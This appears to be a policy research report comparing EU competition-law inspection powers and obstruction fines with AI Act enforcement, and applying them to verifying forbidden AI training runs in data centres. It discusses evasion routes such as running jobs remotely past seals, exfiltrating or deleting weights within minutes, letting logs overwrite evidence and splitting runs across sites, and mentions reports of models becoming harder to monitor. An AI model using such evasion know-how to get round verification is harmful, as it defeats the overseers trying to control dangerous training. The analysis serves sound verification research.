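On 8 October 2026 the Commission fined the Irish insulation maker Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect or misleading information in 2021, during the review of the company's plan to buy a Slovenian rival, Trimo. The fine is larger than any of the four procedural fines in the first table. It falls under the EU Merger Regulation, a separate law that also caps such fines at 1% of turnover and covers negligence.

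The Commission fined Kingspan €10 million for each of four infringements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). They concerned how Kingspan tracked the use of its panels compared with other products, whether it had records of bids won and lost, what its board members did, and its research and development. The Commission had alleged six infringements but dropped two after reading Kingspan's reply, as Passive House Plus' *Kingspan fined €40 million by EU* reports.

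RTÉ's *EU alleges Kingspan provided misleading information during Trimo deal* gives the company's 2023 revenue as €8.1 billion. The fine for each infringement was about 0.12% of that, and the total for all four was about 0.5%. The exact share depends on turnover in the year before the decision, but the total is clearly above the 0.3% in the IFF case, even though the Commission found only that Kingspan had been at least negligent. The individual amounts are ordinary, and the total is high because the Commission counted the infringements separately.

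In merger cases, the 1% cap applies to each breach, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Avoid submitting misleading or incorrect information during a merger review process*, so the total can exceed 1%. It could matter a good deal if the Commission counted breaches the same way after an inspection. In the EPH case, it set one fine for two incidents. Deleting five conversations in one morning looks more like a single breach than giving four wrong answers on different subjects does, so a court might not accept five separate fines. But a company that breaks a seal, deletes messages and then lies about both has done three different things, and the Commission would have a fair argument for fining it three times.

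Kingspan's case is a worse model than IFF's for speed. Kingspan notified the deal in March 2021, abandoned it in April 2022 and was fined four and a half years later. The IFF decision took 15 months. A manager deciding whether to delete something may not care much about a fine that the company will pay after the manager has left.

The Commission has fined companies for misleading it in a merger review only four times since the Merger Regulation came into force. The fines include €52 million for General Electric in 2019 and €7.5 million for the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich in 2021, according to Steptoe. General Electric's fine is larger than E.ON's, but the companies differ so much in size that the amounts are a poor guide to how severely the Commission treats each kind of conduct.

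### The cases nobody sees

These cases include only companies whose obstruction was detected. If an employee deleted incriminating messages before the inspectors asked for the phone, and the software found no trace, there is no decision or fine to compare. The same selection affects the failures described above, since Sony's shredding and the cathode-ray tube makers' missing documents are known because the Commission proved those cartels anyway.

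The decisions therefore don't show how often companies obstruct inspections, or what share of obstructions the Commission catches. Plesner sees an increase in obstruction decisions across the EU in recent years. This would be a sign that the fines are failing only if it means that more employees are deleting data. It could also mean that authorities have better software, or that they now open separate cases where they would once have raised the cartel fine.

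The European Commission's explanation of the IFF fine says that 0.3% of turnover is a deterrent amount, but cites no evidence of deterrence, such as data on how companies respond to fines of different sizes. A useful test would compare how often forensic examiners find deletions before and after a well-publicised fine, using the same software on similar companies. The Commission could run this test on the phones and laptops it already copies, although it would miss deletions that leave no trace.

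## The inspection powers the EU already has over technology and AI companies

The EU has copied its competition inspection powers into several newer technology laws. Under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, both from 2022, the Commission can enter the premises of the largest online companies, copy their records and fix seals. Since the summer of 2026 it has also been able to inspect AI companies over some of their AI products, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. If it suspects a problem with the model itself, it can demand documents and access to the model, but it has no right to visit the company.

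### Explaining the algorithm

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies such as Google and Apple whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) explains that Article 23 lets the Commission enter a gatekeeper's premises, examine business records however the company stores them, and take copies. Inspectors may also seal rooms and records, and question staff. These powers follow those in Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003.

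The DMA adds a duty to explain how the company's technology works. Inspectors can require access to and explanations of its "organisation, functioning, IT system, algorithms, data-handling and business practices", and can record the answers. In a competition inspection, companies must help inspectors with computer systems under the general duty to cooperate, much of which the DMA puts in writing.

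The addition is useful because a company whose algorithm favours its own products may have no incriminating emails about it. An inspector might need an engineer to run the algorithm and show how the results change with the input. The Commission may bring auditors or outside experts to help the inspector understand the demonstration, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a reproduction of the law's text.

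The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with matters such as illegal content on very large platforms and search engines, lists in Article 69 almost the same inspection powers as the DMA. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows that under the DSA the records must relate to the service under investigation, whereas the DMA covers records about the business in general. The DSA also extends the powers to "the other person concerned", so officials may have to visit a company other than the platform.

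Each law covers a company that trains AI models only if the company runs a platform or search engine that the law regulates. Any inspection must concern that law's own rules.

### Testing a model without a visit

The EU chose a different approach for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind the main chatbots. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request documents and information from a model's provider (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92) and fine the provider (Article 101). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that they start a year later for models on the market before August 2025.

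The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

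An evaluation can go much deeper than a letter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to demand:

- access through an interface, of the kind that software developers use to send a model questions and receive its answers
- the source code
- the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model
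- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The Commission can require as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It can also set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf.

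The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable, because a provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model to pass. But in Prague, a log file settled how long someone had been connected to a blocked email account. If a provider later disputes a test result, both sides will want to know what the evaluators did. The Commission should therefore keep its own log in these cases, which a court could examine.

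The procedural rules contain no right to enter a building, fix a seal or order a provider to preserve data. The new powers that Stan (2026) described as inspection in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* are therefore not inspection in the competition sense. The law firm Orrick (2024) had pointed out that the AI Act, unlike the DMA and DSA, did not directly empower the Commission to conduct inspections or interviews, except where it acted as a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law.

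This probably matters little for testing what a known model can do. Officials with the weights and enough computing power can learn far more about it than they would by visiting a data centre. But they start from the model the provider shows them, so an evaluation will not reveal a second model that the company never mentioned, or show that the company used more computing power than it declared. According to Uuk, an open letter to EU leaders in November said that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

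### A higher price for refusing

A provider that refuses access for an evaluation, or gives incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A negligent breach is enough for a fine, as under Regulation 1/2003, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, three times the maximum for obstructing a competition inspection.

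The ratio between the fine for obstruction and the fine for the infringement itself matters more than the amount of either. In competition law, the maximum cartel fine is ten times the maximum for obstruction, but Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% ceiling for withholding information as for breaking the rules on models. If both fines were at the maximum, hiding evidence would save a provider money only if it reduced the chance of being fined for breaking the rules by more than the chance of being caught hiding it, so a provider that expects to be caught would have nothing to gain.

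That calculation leaves out the Commission's power to keep a model off the market, which in urgent cases it can use before it opens formal proceedings. A company whose main product is one model could lose far more from this than from a 3% fine, so it may still have a strong reason to hide evidence of a serious danger.

### The amendment of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to include the competition model. It applies to AI systems, meaning the products that people use, and gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of them. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot, although national authorities remain responsible for some uses, including certain systems for banks, police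 and courts. The second is AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine.

The AI Office already had some powers over the first group. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the original Article 75, which gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority where the same provider had developed both the model and the system. The amendment adds Article 75a, which specifies what those powers mean in an inspection. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal premises and records. They may also inspect remotely, which the Commission so far only plans to do in competition cases.

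| | Regulation 1/2003 | DMA and DSA | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Examine and copy records | Yes | Yes | Only what the provider hands over | Yes |
| Demand access to the technology | No separate power | Yes | Yes, for an evaluation | Yes |
| Fix seals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The resemblance to competition law is deliberate. According to a working paper of the Council of the EU, national authorities are meant to help the Commission, for example with on-site investigations, much as they do in competition cases. If a company resists, the national authority must assist the Commission and call the police where appropriate. The national judge also has the same role as in competition cases.

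Article 75a lets officials use their powers before the AI Office opens a formal investigation, which is when it must notify the company. Officials must tell the national authority before an inspection, but nothing in the article requires them to tell the company before they arrive.

The amendment also lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, similar to the order the Commission wants for competition cases. This could cover chat logs, test results or old versions of a model, if they relate to a system within the Office's remit.

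The rules on fines for obstruction are less clear. Failing to comply with a measure under Article 75a falls into the AI Act's 3% category, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection. It can also recover its costs if it finds a violation. But unlike Regulation 1/2003, the Act has no separate fine for broken seals. Officials would have to show that the company failed to comply with a measure, and a company in E.ON's position could argue that a cleaner's mistake is not its own failure. EU judges would probably reject this argument, since they have held companies responsible for outside IT staff, but a separate fine would have avoided the dispute.

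The daily penalties also have a gap, because the list of what they can enforce does not expressly mention an order to retain data, though they would be little use against a deletion.

### The draft rules of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for cases about AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they cover access to the evidence, business secrets and the time limits for fines. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. Under the rules already adopted for AI models, the period also restarts after a request for documents or for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings.

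The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, broadly supports the rules and asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the rules by early December. Officials do not need the rules to inspect a company or order it to retain data, because both powers come from Article 75a, which is already in force.

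### At the door of a data centre

Suppose a company sells a chatbot based on its own model and is training the next model in a data centre it owns near Frankfurt. If AI Office officials suspected that the chatbot broke the AI Act, they could arrive at the data centre tomorrow, copy data, question engineers and seal a room overnight.

At present, few suspected breaches would justify inspecting a data centre. The rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules already in force include bans on certain practices, such as generating intimate images of people without their consent, and the duty to mark AI-generated content. Evidence that a company broke these rules might well be in its offices or in the chatbot's records rather than on the machines training the chatbot's successor.

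Officials have no right to enter a company's premises because they suspect that its new model is dangerous or that the company has understated its computing power. Those suspicions fall under the rules on models, so officials could ask for documents and perhaps for access to the model. Even this is uncertain while training continues, because the definition of a general-purpose model, part of which appears in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission can order a provider not to release a model, so it must have some power before release, but it is less clear how early that power begins. A company could argue that a half-trained model is still in development.

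Officials inspecting a company over the chatbot could not search freely for evidence about the new model. The AI Act lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the whole Act, so a document they found by chance might support a case about the model. But if they had planned to search for it, the company could rely on the Deutsche Bahn judgment to object. Deutsche Bahn was a competition case, but its reasoning about a company's rights of defence should also apply to inspections under the AI Act.

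Officials might also have no right to enter a data centre where the AI company leases its computers from another firm. Article 75a covers the premises "of the operator concerned", and a firm that only rents out servers is not obviously an operator under the AI Act. Officials could still enter the AI company's offices, try a remote inspection, or order the company to preserve its data on the rented machines.

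The Commission could enter a data centre under Regulation 1/2003 if it suspected a cartel and expected to find evidence there. It could also enter under the DMA or DSA if the company and the suspicion fell within those laws. But none of these laws provides for routine visits to check which models a data centre is training.

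## Applying the model to an AI data centre

EU officials do not yet have the power to enter a data centre on suspicion that someone there is training a dangerous model. Suppose an international agreement forbids training AI models above a certain size without approval, and gives its inspectors the powers that the Commission has in competition cases. The inspectors could seal the hardware to keep people away from it, but staff could still control a training run by logging in remotely. Copying everything to search it later would take months, and the most important files are too valuable to take away. The legal rules on obstruction would transfer better than these tools, at least to companies, but a state could ignore them because no court could fine it.

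### A suspected training run

The data centre in this example has 50,000 AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of working memory. A property company owns the building and leases it to a cloud company, which runs the machines. An AI developer rents all the computing time. The developer has declared that it uses the chips only to answer questions from users of its existing models.

Another government thinks the site's electricity use looks more like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats this kind of suspicion as a statistical test, which assumes that the site runs its declared workload and looks for a power draw that doesn't fit. But the paper's model uses values for a single accelerator board. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues warned that even detailed power data from inside a data centre could not yet reliably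 show what the chips were computing. Power readings might justify an inspection, as plausible evidence does in competition law, but they would not prove a breach.

The government therefore asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected breach of an international agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests such inspections for AI, modelled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and go through activity logs and training records. The paper also names hiding hardware and doctoring the logs as obvious ways to cheat.

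*Article X*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a country 24 hours to let inspectors into a site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. Those measures could stop someone from removing a missile, but not from sending data out by cable. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, or 108 terabytes in 24 hours. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. At that speed, someone could send the model abroad in about 27 minutes, and could delete it even faster.

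The inspectors would therefore have to arrive unannounced, or have equipment monitoring the connection before they give notice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence of chip use at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. But someone has to install that equipment before any suspicion arises, whereas the Commission needs nothing on a company's premises before an inspection begins.

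### Seals on machines that keep running

Once inside, the inspectors could put seals in at least four kinds of places:

| Sealed item | What an intact seal indicates | What staff could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Door of the server hall | Nobody used that door | Run any job remotely |
| Rack of servers | Nobody swapped its chips or drives | Changed the job or deleted files through software |
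| Crate of spare chips | Nobody installed the spares | Used the chips already running |
| Unused network port | Nobody plugged in a cable there | Sent data through the ports in use |

The seals would be useful against hidden or swapped hardware. But unlike the papers in E.ON's sealed room, the servers in a sealed rack keep running, and an engineer can stop the job, change it or delete its results remotely. The developer could even finish the forbidden run overnight without breaking a seal.

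Seals become more useful if the inspectors disconnect something first, because an intact seal then indicates that nobody has reconnected it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. The crudest is to unplug particular servers or the whole site, which inspectors can confirm with cameras or from the power draw. A milder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could keep fast links to each other but have only a slow link to the rest. The slow link would be enough to carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The inspectors could seal the altered cabling, and the developer could keep serving its customers.

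Unplugging chips also destroys evidence, because the contents of their working memory are lost when the power goes off. The inspectors would have to secure the data they needed from that memory first, and the suspected run would continue while they did so. The Commission's inspectors in Munich did not face this problem, because locking a door does not damage the papers behind it.

Another difficulty is the number of seals. At 72 chips to a rack, the site's 50,000 chips fill about 695 racks, which would need nearly 1,400 seals if each rack opens at the front and back. Repairs are also a problem. If 5% of the chips fail each year, about seven fail every day, and each failure would give a technician an innocent reason to break a seal. During a three-day inspection, the operator could leave the 20 or so failed chips unrepaired with little effect on the site. If the seals stayed on for months,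 an inspector would have to attend the repairs or check a photographic record of them.

### The nuclear inspectors' seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has far more experience with seals than the Commission. Its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, so the data centre's 1,400 would be about 5% of that year's total.

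Inspectors use the IAEA's traditional metal seal once and send it back for analysis, to confirm that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes a fibre-optic seal called COBRA. A camera records its unique pattern after installation, and inspectors take another picture on each later visit and compare the two. The Commission had no such pictures in Munich. A newer seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate has unique patterns etched into its parts, and the IAEA says that inspectors can verify it on site.

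The IAEA says it also uses more than 1,400 cameras. The latest have housings that reveal tampering, and inspectors can review the recordings on a visit or receive them in real time. In a data centre, cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips or changed the cabling. Data centres already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors would want to install their own.

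The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because the seals there protect material that is itself the concern. Knowing that nobody has opened a container of uranium therefore helps a great deal. The chips in a data centre, however, are legal, and only some uses of them are forbidden. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. A camera pointed at the racks would record the same footage in both cases.

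### Freezing accounts and stopping the clock

The inspectors would next ask the cloud company to block the developer's accounts, as the Commission's inspectors did with email accounts in Prague. But blocking an engineer's password doesn't stop a job the engineer has already started. A large training run usually operates under an account that belongs to software, not a person. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, may restart the run automatically after a fault. Engineers may also have access keys that work without a password.

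The inspectors would need a full list of these accounts and keys. The cloud company's administrators are best able to provide it, but they can also create new accounts and keys. At EPH, one uninformed technician undid the block, and a data centre might have administrators working shifts on three continents.

Inspectors could reduce this dependence by having the scheduler accept a change only if both an inspector and an administrator approve it, much like the shared password in Kraków. But an administrator might still get round this rule, because the cloud company controls the machine that enforces it. During a short inspection, a more realistic aim is to record what administrators do. The inspectors could have every command copied immediately to a machine they brought with them, so that an administrator could not later edit the record unnoticed.

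Even honest administrators may lose evidence, because many systems overwrite their oldest log entries when storage fills up. If the site's monitoring software records one kilobyte per chip per second, it produces 4.3 terabytes a day across the site and fills a 30-terabyte store in a week. If a forbidden run ended eight days before the inspection, its log entries would already be gone without anyone having deleted them. A dishonest administrator could make the log ten times as detailed, which would reduce the week to about 17 hours.

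Software may overwrite checkpoints too. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights and training state, saved so that a run can resume after a fault. One checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would take up roughly 14 terabytes with a common training method. If the developer saves one every hour and keeps only the latest five, every checkpoint that existed when the inspectors arrived at 9 a.m. will be gone by 2 p.m.

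The inspectors should therefore have the cloud company switch off automatic deletion before they seal or search anything. This would be cheap compared with the computing itself. Keeping every hourly checkpoint takes 336 terabytes a day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive in a similar calculation, and at that price the storage costs about $15,000 a day. The paper also uses a price of $2 an hour to run an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, so running 50,000 of them costs $2.4 million a day. Even if storage cost five times as much, it would add only about 3% to the cost of computing.

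Cost is therefore a weak objection to a preservation order here, although it may be a good one for a company with thousands of employee mailboxes. Security is a better objection, because every extra checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this kind of risk when companies must keep sensitive data, including encryption and storage periods of perhaps a few days.

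### What the inspectors could copy

At 10 gigabits a second, the copying would take this long:

| Data | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| Working memory of 45 chips | 8.6 terabytes | 1.9 hours |
| One checkpoint | About 14 terabytes | About 3 hours |
| Working memory of all 50,000 chips | 9,600 terabytes | 89 days |

The last row shows that the Commission could not use its usual method of copying everything and searching it later. A connection 40 times as fast would cut the 89 days to just over two, but the inspectors would still need storage for 9,600 terabytes. Memory contents also change constantly during training, so a copy that takes days would mix data from different moments unless the chips were idle. Keeping them idle for 89 days would waste about $213 million of computing.

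A random sample is much more practical. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 chips, or 5%, are being used for the forbidden run. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include none of these is about 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls just below 10% at 45 chips. Copying the memory of 45 chips would take less than two hours and give the inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. They would have to choose the chips themselves and copy the memory before anyone could clear it.

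Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already based an inspection system on sampling. Software built into the chips would take snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments and store a hash of each. The developer would have to keep a record of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could learn little from a fragment of a model's weights alone, but could check whether the declared training produces that fragment.

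Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere among ten million chips, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors at the time. Larger runs take fewer checks to find because they leave traces on more chips. But the method depends on chips that already log traces of training runs, so it would not help inspectors at a site with ordinary chips.

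### Why the weights should stay where they are

The inspectors could copy the weights alone in less than half an hour, but they shouldn't take the copy away. When the Commission copies a sales director's emails, the company can carry on much as before, provided the officials keep the emails confidential. But a model's weights are the product itself, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. If governments had restricted the model because it was dangerous, a copy at the inspectors' headquarters would also give thieves a second place to steal it from.

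The inspectors could promise to wipe their equipment afterwards, as Commission inspectors do. But Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a piece of data. A developer might accept the word of EU officials who answer to a court, but it would be less willing to trust a team that includes people from a rival country.

Companies have blocked inspections over trade secrets before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug makers lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

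Hashing would solve part of the problem. The inspectors could have every chip's memory hashed in parallel, which would take just over three minutes at one gigabyte a second per chip. The 50,000 hashes would fit into 1.6 megabytes. The developer could then keep the data, and checking it against the hashes later would reveal any substitution. But the hashes would not show whether the training was forbidden, so someone would still have to test the data.

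### Testing a run on site

One kind of test repeats a small part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying training runs by scientists, works like this:

1. The scientist divides the run into short segments, hashes the checkpoints and combines the hashes into a single code, which goes on a public record. After that, nobody can alter a checkpoint without the code failing to match.
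2. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted when the code was recorded, selects some of the segments. The scientist keeps these and can delete the rest.
3. A second scientist restores the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded end of the segment. An honest segment matches apart from small rounding differences.

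Thirty random checks would catch at least one faked segment with a probability of about 96% if a developer had faked 10% of the segments, but about 3% if it had faked one in a thousand. A related proposal, *Training Witnesses* (2026), has the training software produce a record that others can check with much less work than repeating the run, though longer runs still take more work to check.

These methods are good at exposing a false account of a declared run. The developer in the example has declared no run, so the inspectors have nothing to repeat. They would first have to show that the declared work could not have kept all the chips busy. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspectors verify the entries, and the chip-hours left unaccounted for have to be too few for a forbidden run. With 50,000 chips, there are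 1.2 million chip-hours to account for every day.

A second kind of test lets the inspectors ask questions without seeing the files. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads the private data on the developer's side and answers each question with true, false, unsure or error. The developer limits the number of questions. Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions would release at most 250 bytes through the answers, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. A few well-chosen questions could still reveal a trade secret, such as whether the developer uses a particular training method. Both sides keep a hashed record of the conversation, which could later show what the inspectors asked.

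Harack and colleagues propose a stricter version of the Commission's sealed envelope. Hardware would encrypt selected data, such as a finished model, with one key from the developer and one from the inspectors, so that neither could open it alone. A neutral data centre that both sides trust would test the model, and the inspectors would release their key to the developer only after the test. A company can keep using its original files while the Commission holds a sealed envelope, but this scheme would stop the developer from using its own model until the check was over, giving it a strong reason to cooperate. But the hardware would have to be in place before training, and a developer who had secretly kept an unencrypted copy would lose nothing.

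*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes instead that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspections would ensure that the monitoring devices are properly wired, and seals would be only one layer of protection. This approach seems easier for a suspicious developer to accept, but the inspectors would have to trust equipment in a building that the other side controls.

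None of this would help much today. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the tools were still not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down.

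### Asking the engineers

The inspectors could also question staff, as Commission inspectors can. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among six main layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough if fully developed. They treat inspections for hidden data centres as only a supplement, because a determined state could get round them.

A large training run involves many people who might disclose it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A treaty could offer rewards such as money or asylum to engineers who come forward, as competition law offers leniency to cartel members who do so. *Article X* includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

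Questioning staff will probably become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a run is for. A state could also limit the secret to a small group and watch them closely. But questioning requires no special chips, and an engineer can explain what a job was meant to do, which a seal or a power meter does not show.

### Owner, tenant or developer

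Suppose someone obstructs the inspection of a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion. The 1% cap in the EU's competition rules would allow a fine of up to $500 million. The fine would be $150 million at the starting rate in the IFF case and $70 million at E.ON's rate. The chips in this example cost $70 million for 29 days.

Such fines would deter even less than they do in the largest cartel cases, because obstruction could help the developer keep a valuable model as well as avoid a penalty. If obstruction raised the chance of keeping a $10 billion model by 10 percentage points, the developer would gain $1 billion on average, twice the maximum fine. Daily penalties for refusing entry could reach about $6.8 million, nearly three times the daily cost of the chips. But a developer three days from finishing the run would pay only about $21 million to keep inspectors out until then.

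It is also unclear whom to fine. E.ON controlled its own building, but three companies share control of the data centre. A guard at the property company might lift a seal, an administrator at the cloud company might unblock an account, or an engineer at the developer might delete checkpoints from home.

The EPH ruling on outside IT staff suggests that the developer would be liable for an administrator who followed its instructions, but it would be harder to hold the developer liable for the guard, who works for someone else. The inspection decision should therefore name all three companies and make each responsible for what it controls: the owner for doors and guards, the tenant for hardware, accounts and logs, and the developer for its jobs, its data and the instructions it gives.

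This division has two weaknesses. First, if a log shows that someone used a shared administrator account but not who it was, the tenant and the developer can blame each other. Making them jointly liable would give both a reason to keep better records, and the cloud company could avoid liability by showing that it had carried out the inspectors' instructions. Second, because fines are based on turnover, obstruction costs least when the smallest company does it. If the property company has revenue of $200 million, its maximum fine is $2 million, which the developer could easily reimburse. The cap should therefore depend on the turnover of whoever benefits from the obstruction, if the inspectors can prove who that is.

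### When a state obstructs

A government might run the data centre itself, or order a private operator to refuse entry, much as China forbade cooperation in the Nuctech case. The EU can at least fine Nuctech's European subsidiaries. But if two states are in dispute over a data centre in one of them, there may be no court that can impose a fine and nobody who can collect it.

A treaty could make the refusal count against the state. Baker and colleagues suggest defining it as a breach of procedure and presuming that it hides a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Shavit likewise points to financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. The court in E.ON was more cautious, shifting the burden of proof to the company only after the Commission had produced solid evidence. Caution makes sense between states too, since a government may refuse because it fears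 spying. The presumption should be stronger if the government has also turned down a less intrusive check, such as an on-site test that reveals only the result.

But a presumption of guilt only gives other governments a reason to act. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses. The inspectors could ask for clarification, focus on the suspicious site and then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that some or all of the state's AI clusters go offline during the investigation. The other governments could also impose part of a penalty on ambiguous evidence, so that a state cannot get away with a series of small violations. All of this depends on what those governments are willing to do. Withholding a decryption key, as Harack and colleagues propose, would at least take effect without a further political decision.

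Governments may be unwilling to request an inspection. Under *Article X*, a majority of the treaty's executive council must approve each one, and inspectors may carry out at most 20 a year in any one country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements, warn that countries do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They recommend continuous monitoring as the main safeguard, with anomalies in computing use automatically triggering an inspection.

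A violator can try to stay just below the threshold of an automatic trigger, and false alarms would expose innocent states to inspections. An automatic trigger still seems better than relying on an accusation. It would only open an investigation, and competition law also requires much less evidence for that than for a fine.

### Arms control or competition law

AI verification researchers draw mainly on arms control. Wasil and colleagues cite American inspections of Russian nuclear weapons, the OPCW and the IAEA's seals. They also cite American financial regulators on whistleblowers and suspicious payments, but no competition authority. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also draws lessons from nuclear weapons verification. Arms control is a natural model for agreements between states, and weapons inspectors know how to work in places full of military secrets.

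Competition law is more useful for dealing with the people who run the computers. Weapons inspectors often count objects, such as warheads on a missile, but competition inspectors work in offices where an employee can destroy evidence in minutes, and they need that employee's colleagues to help prevent this. The courts have already answered questions that would come up on the first day of a data centre inspection, such as whether a careless password reset counts as obstruction. A treaty could adopt those answers without waiting for new chips to be developed.

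The model also needs little preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace technology that isn't ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspections as established, though invasive.

The first objection to the analogy is that inspectors may act too late. A cartel leaves records of what people agreed, and the Commission can use a three-year-old email to impose a fine. If a forbidden training run succeeds, the resulting model may be out of reach by the time inspectors understand the logs, and a fine years later will not recover it. Physical inspections also cannot monitor a site continuously, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, so a developer could stop the run before the inspectors arrive and resume it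 after they leave.

Cartels also have a settled legal definition, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as one training run. Panda's remark that definitions are both annoying and critical applies here. A developer could split a run among ten data centres, each of which would look harmless to a team inspecting only that site. Courts treat companies in the same group as one undertaking, and a treaty would need a similar rule for adding up the computing done for the same model.

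Competition inspectors have a court to review what they do and national police to help them enter premises. They can leave most of a company's data where it is and still win their case with a few emails, and no competition authority has ever had to prove that a company was not in a cartel. At a data centre, a few files might also be enough to prove that a forbidden run took place. But to clear an innocent developer, the inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing time on 50,000 chips.
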